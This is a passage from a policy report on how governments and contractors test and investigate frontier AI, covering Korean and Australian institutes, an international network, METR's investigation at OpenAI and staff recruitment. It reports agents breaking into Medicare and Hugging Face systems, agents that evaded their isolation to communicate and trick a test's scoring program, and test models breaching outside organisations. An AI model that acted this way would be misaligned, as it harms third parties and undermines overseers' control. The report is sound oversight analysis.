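South Korea's law applies the same threshold as California's to developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. They must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and send the minister the results. The law also covers conduct abroad that affects South Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The minister can demand documents, send inspectors and order a company to correct a breach.

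South Korea's law puts compulsory reports and people who can judge them under the same ministry. The US centre does not receive compulsory reports, and critics of the EU AI Office say it lacks people who can judge them. However, the law does not explicitly give the Korean institute the right to run unreleased models. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large American developer would therefore obey mainly to protect its business and reputation in South Korea.

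### Australia's institute and the Medicare breach

Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025. The government plans for the institute to monitor and test AI, share what it learns, and advise ministers and regulators, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*. The institute has its own technical specialists and works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. According to Shepparton News, the institute had begun testing models under its general manager, Kate Conroy, whom the government appointed in May 2026.

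OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal the following month. OpenAI found the breach in its own records, and the institute had no part in detecting it. Services Australia confirmed the weakness in its server on 15 September with help from penetration testers, who look for flaws by attacking a system. The institute learned of the case about four days later. At a parliamentary hearing, OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

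The institute's part in examining the breach is less clear. The Signals Directorate helped with the forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Public bodies responsible for cybersecurity, AI and public services took part in the rapid review, which the prime minister's department oversaw. The institute may well have been one of them, but the government has published only the review's recommendations. Albanese suggested that the government withheld the full report for national security reasons.

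This does not prove that the institute did its job badly, since testing models could not have revealed the break-in and the institute was very new. According to GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026), the institute's first publication, in August, was a study the department had commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a nonprofit, on the risks that arise when different organisations' agents interact.

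The Australian institute's budget limits what it can do. ADM+S, a research centre that studies automated decision-making, puts the institute's budget at A$29.4 million over four years, while techAU's *Australia's National AI Plan* gives A$29.9 million. Either figure comes to a little over US$5 million a year, about half the American centre's regular budget and one-fifteenth of the British institute's. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry's members that it was spending over US$500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaving agents, and it didn't suggest that a government could search its logs more cheaply. At that rate, the institute's yearly budget would pay for about ten days of review.

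The breach is likely to give the institute a larger role, since the government wants it to support the new regulator. A parliamentary committee's final report also recommends more funding for the institute, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman. The committee wants "embedded evaluators" who could see a laboratory's systems and activities much as an employee does. This would bring testers much closer to where OpenAI found the breach, but Australia would have to hire or borrow the evaluators.

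### An international network

One purpose of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is to let members draw on one another's work. Institutes and government offices from ten members founded it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members. The founding statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes members as technical organisations that help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI. Membership does not entitle an institute to see another member's unpublished results or a developer's models.

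In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the United States and Britain had already done with their own institutes. Britain became its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) says the change reflected a new emphasis on developing testing methods. That emphasis made the network easier to hold together, since governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to score tests. But governments can't learn what a developer is doing from better testing methods alone.

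### Ten languages, two models

The network's first joint test, in 2024, used one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The next, which Singapore led, examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. Few institutes could have done this alone, because an English-speaking tester cannot easily judge whether a Telugu answer about a crime is dangerous, or whether the Telugu question was natural.

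The testers evaluated two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks. An AI model then judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

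The safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. So did the reliability of the AI judge, which makes the results harder to interpret. The share of answers that a judge reports as harmful is:

*reported rate* = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

*h* is the true share of harmful answers, *s* is the share of harmful answers the judge catches, and *f* is the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags. Suppose a model answers harmfully 10% of the time in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers in each. If the judge catches 80% of harmful answers in English but only 50% in Telugu, it will flag 12.5% of all answers in English and 9.5% in Telugu. The model would look safer in Telugu only because the judge missed more harmful answers in that language.

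The testers concluded that institutes need translations adapted to local culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers, and judges whose instructions have passed hard tests. These lessons would help a government buying a chatbot for its citizens. But the models were already public, so the exercise revealed nothing about what companies were building.

### Why two laboratories get different results

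Agents are harder to compare because each laboratory must also choose the agents' tools, instructions and time limits. A joint test in 2025 examined agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. Britain, Singapore and Japan led it, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests. The testers mainly wanted to study problems of method and did not aim to rank the models.

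One such problem is the number of attempts. If an agent solves a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in *k* attempts is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five. Two laboratories could therefore test it on the same task and correctly report different figures, 20% for the average attempt and 67% for the best of five. The 67% figure matters more if an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, and the 20% figure matters more if a single failure sets off an alarm.

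The institutes in Singapore and South Korea later studied whether agents leak data during ordinary work, finishing in June 2026. They agreed on the main features of the agents' software and on how to score the agents, but each built its own test environment to see how much a result depends on the simulated office or website in which the agent works. If a model leaks data in one environment and protects it in the other, a ministry should not rely on either result alone.

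Around its 2026 meeting in Seoul, the network completed guidance for outside evaluators based on some of this experience. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers choosing a benchmark that fits the question, keeping the model's settings and the scoring comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping proper logs. France's institute also advises small teams to decide first which decision the result will inform, and to start with a light test to see whether a longer one is worth the effort.

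Laboratories can agree and still be wrong, since they may share the same faulty test. But unless institutes use the same settings, a government cannot tell whether a model has improved since an earlier institute tested it or whether the later institute gave it more time.

### Can a country without a frontier developer monitor development?

Such a country can monitor products fairly well with its own resources. Its institute can test the models on sale and study how people use them. If UK AISI's estimate is right, the institute could also test open-weight models to learn roughly what cyberattack capabilities the best closed models had about half a year earlier.

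Institutes may also be unable to retest a commercial model if their country loses access to it. In July 2026 the Australian Academy of Science's *To make AI work for Australia's interests* complained that Australian researchers and companies had lost access to the most advanced models the month before, when the United States restricted them to its own nationals.

To monitor development itself, a government has to rely on someone else's information. Australia hopes to attract developers to train models there, which it believes would give authorities more "access and influence", Information Age reports. The parliamentary committee wants Australian agencies to have early access to models trained in the country. Officials could inspect a local data centre and would have some leverage over a company with assets in the country. But the developer could train a model in Australia and use it internally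 in California, and an American company would still have to obey American export controls.

Australia's planned law may also help, but like a British right of access, it would work best on developers that want customers in the country. So a country without a frontier developer can monitor some development, but only as much as developers, their home governments or better-connected partners allow.

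### Sharing access

The Australian committee suggests that laboratories training abroad could meet its requirements through the network of institutes. One team of evaluators inside a laboratory could then serve several countries. This would require fewer of the scarce experts, and developers would not have to explain the same model to each government. Institutes could also divide the work, with Singapore testing models in different languages, for example, and Britain testing their use in cyberattacks. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* reports that the two countries have already agreed to share findings and exchange staff.

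There are serious security objections. Every additional institute that can use a model without safeguards is another place from which someone could steal access or let an agent escape. If each of ten institutes had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The 2% is only an illustration, but even an experienced institute can lose control of a test, as UK AISI did in July 2026 when agents in a cyber test acted against real people and organisations. Shared questions can also end up in training data. The United States has already asked developers to withhold models from Britain, one of its closest allies, so it is unlikely to give nine other members access at once.

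Sharing results is easier to defend than sharing models. One or two institutes with good security could test the model and send the others their methods, scores and main warnings. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding dangerous details, such as test data on biological weapons and successful jailbreaks. This arrangement would leave everyone else dependent on the testers' competence and candour, though a visiting evaluator from another member could check the work on site without taking any copies home.

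Incident reports need even less protection. A warning that an agent has broken into a Medicare server requires no access to the model and reveals few trade secrets. The network could agree that any member that learns of such a break-in will tell the affected country within a day or two. The agreement would have to cover warnings to governments outside the network, because an agent looking for statistics may try a server in any country.

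## Work left to nonprofits, contractors and auditors

Governments can leave some of this testing to others by paying an outside body to take measurements, relying on measurements that donors have funded, or getting developers to hire auditors. How useful the results are depends partly on who can refuse access, withhold payment or end the work.

### Paying for tests

The EU AI Office offered contracts worth €9.08 million to support its supervision of general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The European Union said in its tender notice that the Office needed outside help to assess the risks these models pose. It divided the work into six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from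 how people and institutions use AI. The sixth covers software and cloud computing for testing agents.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are two other nonprofits, SecureBio and SaferAI. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on manipulation. Technopolis Group, a consultancy that had helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice, is working on sociotechnical risks with partners including academics from Leiden and Oxford. METR has a contract with the Office on methods for assessing loss of control.

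The contractors for the five risks have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm and what level of ability should cause concern. They fit existing public tests into this scheme and write new ones that remain private to the Commission. They also run larger studies on request and regularly brief the Office on new models and incidents. SecureBio, for example, will supply its existing tests of virology knowledge, write others to fill gaps, and compare models' scores with those of human experts.

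If the Office divided the money equally among the lots over three years, each would get:

€9.08 million ÷ (6 × 3) ≈ €0.5 million a year

That would pay for a few specialists. All six lots together cost about €3 million a year, less than a twentieth of UK AISI's budget, so the contracts can supplement the Office's own safety staff but not replace them. The Commission keeps the new tests, following Whittlestone and Clark's advice that a government should own its core infrastructure. Keeping them also makes it harder for developers to train models on the questions.

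The workshops need more caution because deciding what level of ability should worry officials is partly a political judgment. Contractors may also have an interest in the Office's decisions. For example, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI wants the Office to concentrate on the most capable models without waiting for an incident. Her advice may well be right, but SaferAI belongs to a group that the Office could pay to test those models.

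The US centre signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory can give its partner staff and equipment but not money, so the centre is collaborating with OpenMined rather than hiring it. They want to find ways to evaluate AI systems when the model, the data or the test must stay confidential. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. Such software could let a government tester send a program to a developer's server and get back only the score. Keeping the test questions secret from the developer as well would be harder.

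The US centre has also paid for tests. SecureBio (2026) describes its European work as its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after an award from the centre. Sharing a supplier means neither government has to start from scratch, but a mistake in SecureBio's tests could mislead both at once.

UK AISI has used a contract to avoid the difficulty of hiring. The institute runs the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In an April 2025 notice, AISI (2025) said it needed an outside organisation to find, employ and pay the specialists who would write the report. The contract was worth £720,000, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *International Resource* (2025). The supplier was Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, according to Stotles'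 *International Resource*. The department published the award less than four weeks after the notice.

### METR and its funders

Governments use METR's work, such as its time horizons, but did not commission most of it. METR is funded mainly by donations. It names more than a dozen sources, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The list gives no amounts, so one or two donors could be providing most of the money.

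METR accepts no payment from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its earlier policy, which founder Elizabeth Barnes described in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, allowed donations from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. She acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and mentioned that developers let it use their models for free. METR still accepts this free access, and testing would be much more expensive without it.

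The ban does not apply to governments. UK AISI donates to METR and planned to have it review the misbehaviour of agents in AISI's own July 2026 cyber tests, so METR would be judging one of its funders. When METR assesses companies, it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove, and it should do the same here.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much an outside body can learn with a developer's consent. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a particular flaw. METR and OpenAI agreed to an investigation on 29 July, and the investigators planned to start that evening. Two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits.

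*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym were impossible to break into by the intended method, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

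OpenAI published a separate report on the attack. Redwood's contribution, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), summarises the joint findings and does not describe another investigation, so there were two reports on how the agents behaved, one of them by OpenAI.

OpenAI had a good deal of control over the joint investigation. It set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and had one of the seven agreed questions added. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general account of the investigation's terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model responsible for most of the attack. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI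 removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

The investigators could ask for records but could not search OpenAI's systems. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They told the company this set was too incomplete, and it invited them back to examine a broader set of 1,196. To check that set, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The check was sensible, although OpenAI supplied both the transcripts and the message board records.

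Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It made mistakes, its analysis sometimes favoured the agent whose transcript it was reading, and the investigators could have missed deliberate deception. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, equal to 4% of the US centre's yearly appropriation.

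Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they wanted companies to keep inviting outside investigators. They say this affected their judgment as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing OpenAI's money did not remove this pressure, because METR also needs companies to give it access.

### What a government investigator could have added

A government investigator with the right powers could have examined events that OpenAI left outside the investigation, including the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Wijk and colleagues also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. A government would particularly want to know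 about other attacks so that it could warn the victims.

The investigator could also have copied records directly from OpenAI and compared them with the company's report. Wijk and colleagues had not seen that report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. They also could not query the internal model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. A legal order could have required OpenAI to run the model again under supervision to test how it would behave in other circumstances.

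No government body clearly had all these powers in July 2026. The US centre and UK AISI depended on consent, and the European Commission's powers had not yet taken effect. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reported that a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the attack. Preserving them could help a later legal case, but it does not replace a technical investigation.

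A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have, by law if necessary, as much access as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes and other transport accidents. The board can demand evidence and reaches its own conclusions, but it does not fine anyone. It also lets manufacturers' engineers help establish the facts, which suggests that legal powers need not end cooperation.

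METR's own proposal is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. This would make invitations like OpenAI's normal practice, but a company could still refuse.

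METR had the advantage of being able to publish its findings, while the White House had told the US centre to stop publishing assessments of models. An official investigation might have obtained more evidence from OpenAI but kept the results secret.

### Auditors inside the laboratory

Governments can also leave testing to auditors that developers hire. The Accord, for example, asks each signatory to appoint one. An auditor who comes once a year may miss what happens between visits. Embedded evaluators, which the Australian parliamentary committee also wants, would work inside a laboratory for long periods and report to people outside it.

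The Hugging Face case shows why having evaluators work alongside a developer's staff could help. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. If staff knew this at the time, an evaluator working with them could have asked about it two months before the attack. METR's team arrived more than two weeks after the attack ended.

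The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, have both promoted independent evaluation. But the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit evaluators' access and stop using them. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share the staff's assumptions. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, and fixed terms would make it harder for a company to dismiss them after a bad report.

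California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and people could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. A register would help outsiders spot an auditor with a bad record, but a developer could still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

Suppose three registered auditors each have an 80% chance of finding a serious flaw, independently of one another, and the developer can tell in advance which of them would miss it. The chance that at least one would miss it is:

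1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

The developer could therefore get a clean report about half the time. If someone else picked the auditor at random, the chance would be only 20%. Real developers cannot predict an auditor's findings so well, but they can learn which auditors tend to be strict.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would no longer choose their own auditors, and would pay a fee to finance the system. The proposal draws on US supervision of public companies' auditors. Congress created a board for that purpose in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed despite clean reports from an auditor it paid.

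| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, by agreement | The developer | Depends on the agreement; METR refuses developers' money | The developer |
| California's proposed register | The developer, from the enrolled auditors | The developer | The developer |
| The proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that join, through a fee | Presumably the clearinghouse, though a developer might leave the scheme |

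The proposal's main weakness is that participation would be voluntary, so developers with the most to hide could stay out. Congress could address this by making membership a condition of selling AI to the government. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened federal agencies' independence, but a federal clearinghouse would also be exposed to political pressure. Assigning auditors at random from a published list would leave officials less room to interfere.

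### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests models' cyber abilities for developers. In the summer of 2026 it emerged that models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had entered outside organisations' computer systems during tests involving Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). The OpenAI case was separate from the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test OpenAI ran itself.

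Anthropic made its cases public on 30 July. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations, the first in April. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the cases to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which had left the machines connected to the internet although the models' instructions said they had no access.

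Meta announced on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular, was still investigating, and would publish a full account once it had the facts.

Irregular's spokesperson told Reuters that Meta's case had the same cause as Anthropic's. Irregular considered it neither an escape from a sealed test environment nor a sophisticated attack. The company said it had no open issues and was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely. It declined to tell Martin whether the same flaw had affected other clients, because its investigation was ongoing.

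The accounts describe the tests' internet access as a mistake, but they differ on who was to blame. Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" suggests that both sides contributed, whereas Meta held its contractor responsible. Anthropic conducted its review with Irregular. This made sense because Irregular had run the test environments, but it meant that Irregular helped investigate its own work.

The problem affected several developers because they relied on the same supplier. This reliance also added a step before a government might hear of an incident. Meta knew about the breach only because Irregular reported it, so officials who relied on Meta would have found out after both companies. No government had hired Irregular for these tests, so none could use a contract to make it answer questions.

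Doing the work in-house would not have guaranteed safe tests, since UK AISI lost control of its own agents that same month. But the institute published a detailed account and answers to ministers and Parliament, whereas a private tester must protect its clients' secrets.

Irregular also comes closer than METR to the privately funded measurement that Whittlestone and Clark warned about. Developers pay for its tests, and two venture capital firms led its $80 million funding round in 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. But the incidents suggest carelessness, and there is no evidence that Irregular chose its tests to please its clients.

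### Is outsourcing worth the risks?

Outsourcing gives a government quick access to people it would struggle to hire, although a new government contract can take much longer to arrange than a private one. METR agreed terms with OpenAI and planned to start work on the same day. The EU invited bids before August 2025, and Technopolis Group held its first meeting with the Office in January 2026. The EU contracts now allow the Office to request further studies, so it should not need another tender for its next urgent question.

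A developer can withdraw an outside tester's access at any time, as critics point out, but it can do the same to the US centre and UK AISI. This is therefore a stronger argument for a legal right of access than for having public employees do the testing. The law could also give that right to accredited private testers, as the FRONTIER Act would for licensed verifiers.

Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. METR doesn't accept developers' money, which helps, but it still needs invitations and free computing from them. A government could pay for the computing, and a body like the proposed clearinghouse could assign the testers. A government could also use government-funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which the Federation of American Scientists wants to check the NSA's assessments. These centres would be less independent of politics than METR because a government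 department sponsors them.

Depending on a few donors could be a problem if one lost interest or disliked a result, but METR has many supporters, which gives it some protection. Governments should probably worry more about depending on a few testers. METR advises the EU and receives money from the UK government, SecureBio has worked for the EU and the US government, and three leading developers have used Irregular. When these organisations agree, governments may be hearing from the same few experts several times.

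Outsourcing can also leave a government with a finished report and nobody who knows how to repeat the work. The Commission reduces this risk by owning its new tests, and the joint workshops should teach its staff something about how the tests work. But tests go out of date within months, and whoever revises them must understand why the old ones failed. A government can reasonably buy difficult experiments and extra labour, but it should keep enough technical staff to choose the questions, inspect the raw records and repeat a sample of the tests. Otherwise it will have to accept its contractors' results without checking them.

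## Recruiting machine learning experts into government

A government that wants its own testers has to recruit from the same small group of people as AI developers, but it pays much less. Money for posts can also run short. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, listed no open technical roles. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated on 30 September, listed all six of the American centre's teams as not hiring. Of the three main bodies, only the EU AI Office was running a large recruitment drive.

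### Counting the experts

Published headcounts for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) differ because they cover different groups of staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that AISI had about 250 staff in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a figure of "roughly 100 employees", but this probably means technical staff only, since otherwise AISI would have lost more than half its staff in nine months.

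Only 71 of the EU AI Office's roughly 140 staff work in the two units that enforce the AI Act, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Most of those in the safety unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe.

Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the AI Office was expanding by 38 people. These are apparently the posts in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), which estimates about 40 openings over 2027. The Commission may postpone or cancel them if the budget falls short. Some openings are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff, so the Office may gain far fewer than 40 engineers.

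Even if the Commission fills every post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027. In December 2024, when about 30 people were implementing the Act, *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), written by a member of the European Parliament, called for more than 200 in 2025. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's lower target of at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

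The American centre describes its teams as small but gives no numbers. Transformer reported in 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. If so, the centre probably has fewer than 85.

### One engineer, four offers

Suppose an experienced research engineer has the citizenships needed to work for each government, and gets an offer from each of them and from a frontier developer. Transformer used exchange rates of $1.35 to the pound and about $1.18 to the euro.

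The AI Security Institute in London lists five pay levels, from £65,000 to £145,000, in *Misuse Red Team*, a vacancy notice open until 30 September 2026. The middle level pays £105,000 to £115,000. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, about £17,900 at that level.

In Washington, the centre advertised for research engineers in February 2026 at $121,785 to $197,200, according to FreshGovJobs' *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026).

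In Brussels, she would probably become a contract agent in the highest of the EU's function groups for such staff. The EU Jobs Aggregator gives the lowest basic salary in that group as €4,449 a month, with an extra 16% for eligible people who move from abroad:

€4,449 × 1.16 × 12 ≈ €61,900 a year

Her experience should put her above that minimum. Transformer found recent jobs at the Office paying up to $120,000. *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024), published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives almost the same maximum, €8,600 a month. EU staff also pay little tax, which narrows the gap in take-home pay.

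| Employer | Yearly offer in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, middle level | $142,000–$155,000, plus pension | AI Security Institute |
| US centre | $121,785–$197,200 | FreshGovJobs |
| EU AI Office | $73,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | EU Jobs Aggregator for the minimum, Transformer for the maximum |
| Frontier developer | $1 million or more | Transformer |

The last figure is the roughest. Transformer reports that technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn packages worth seven figures. This is a journalist's summary, not a pay scale, and much of such a package may be in shares. But even if the developer offered this engineer only half that figure, the offer would still be more than double anything the governments pay.

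The London institute pays at most £145,000, or about $196,000, which is almost the same as Washington's maximum despite London's reputation for paying unusually well. An April 2025 notice on the jobs site Jobijoba listed the same top package. Since then the institute has raised the base salary within it and cut the allowance by the same amount, which adds about £1,700 a year to the pension contribution but leaves total pay unchanged.

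### Who may apply, and how long it takes

UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. The American centre hires only US citizens, and the EU AI Office hires only EU citizens, who must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI experts with EU nationality was "very small".

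A foreign researcher can join the UK institute but may have to wait for security clearance before doing work that involves secrets. The ordinary levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. In the United States, Weekday, another jobs site, lists clearance for intelligence secrets as a requirement for a NIST post leading chemical and biological evaluations.

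None of the three bodies gives an average time to hire. UK AISI's notice describes up to six stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders. In Brussels the process takes several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. The 2026 call closed on 8 September for jobs in 2027, so even someone who applied on the last day would wait almost four months. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords quoted by Computer Weekly, equated 12 months with three generations of frontier models. He was talking about the reorganisation of British ministries, but new models also come out while governments are hiring.

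| | London | Washington | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | – | Most of the safety unit's 40 or so (2026) |
| Highest advertised pay | £145,000 (September 2026) | $197,200 (February 2026) | About $120,000 (2025) |
| Hiring process | Up to six stages (2026) | No ranking of applicants (2026) | Several months (2025) |
| Nationality for technical roles | Almost any (2026) | US (2026) | EU (2026) |
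| Length of contract | – | Extendable up to four years (2026) | One year, extendable to six (2026) |
| Computing | "Ample", with early access to several models (2026) | Tests on its own cloud servers (July 2026) | Partly through an outside contract (2026) |
| Known losses | Chief scientist and a research director (by November 2026) | Directors in 2025 and 2026 | At least two staff to UK AISI (2025) |

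### Ways round the ordinary rules

UK AISI pays more than normal civil service rates by adding a "technical allowance" to the base salary. The allowance makes up between about 39% and 50% of the total, depending on the level. It earns no employer's pension contribution, and a government would probably find it easier to cut than the salary. The institute also borrows staff from other employers on secondment. They arrive quickly but take their knowledge with them when they leave, and someone who expects to return to an AI company has a reason not to upset it.

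The American centre uses direct-hire authority, which NIST may use for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Officials do not have to rank the applicants, and military veterans get no preference. But some odd features of federal hiring remain. NIST's notice for the research engineers requires experience showing competence in "customer service", and a doctorate in machine learning doesn't count towards the qualifications. Agencies can seek permission to pay more than the usual maximum for critical posts, though the centre's advertised salaries are within that maximum.

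Temporary fellowships let the centre bring in people without giving them permanent federal jobs. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits. Universities can also employ people to work on NIST's research. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026), for example, is a post supporting AI evaluation. These people may be more independent of the White House than federal staff, but they depend on outside employers with their own interests. According to MeriTalk, the Future of AI Innovation Act would expand the authority to hire technical experts and require audits of temporary fellows.

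The European Commission relies on contract agents, who can stay for at most six years. It also hires temporary agents, and a European Commission notice (2025) advertised one such post at grades from junior to fairly senior. A third group, seconded national experts, remain employees of their home governments. This saves the Commission money, but an expert may find it awkward to investigate an AI company that their own ministry is trying to attract.

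### The American talent surge

Biden's executive order of October 2023 also began an "AI talent surge" to bring AI specialists into agencies across the federal government. A year later the White House counted more than 250 recruits. Many were still on probation when Trump took office, which gave them few rights to appeal if they were dismissed.

In February 2025 the new administration told agencies to dismiss probationary staff. Press reports described a plan to dismiss about 500 people at NIST, but that figure covered the whole agency and doesn't show how many people, or how many AI experts, actually lost their jobs. There seems to be no official total for the surge's recruits. They were still vulnerable because hiring quickly puts a large share of a government's experts on probation at once.

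The centre's newer recruits may have even less protection. According to NIST's notice for its Frontier Assessment team, they may have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless someone certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Previously, probationers kept their jobs unless a manager decided to dismiss them. Under the new rule, someone whose tests embarrassed a favoured company could lose her job without anyone deciding to dismiss her.

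### What the Institute for Progress proposes

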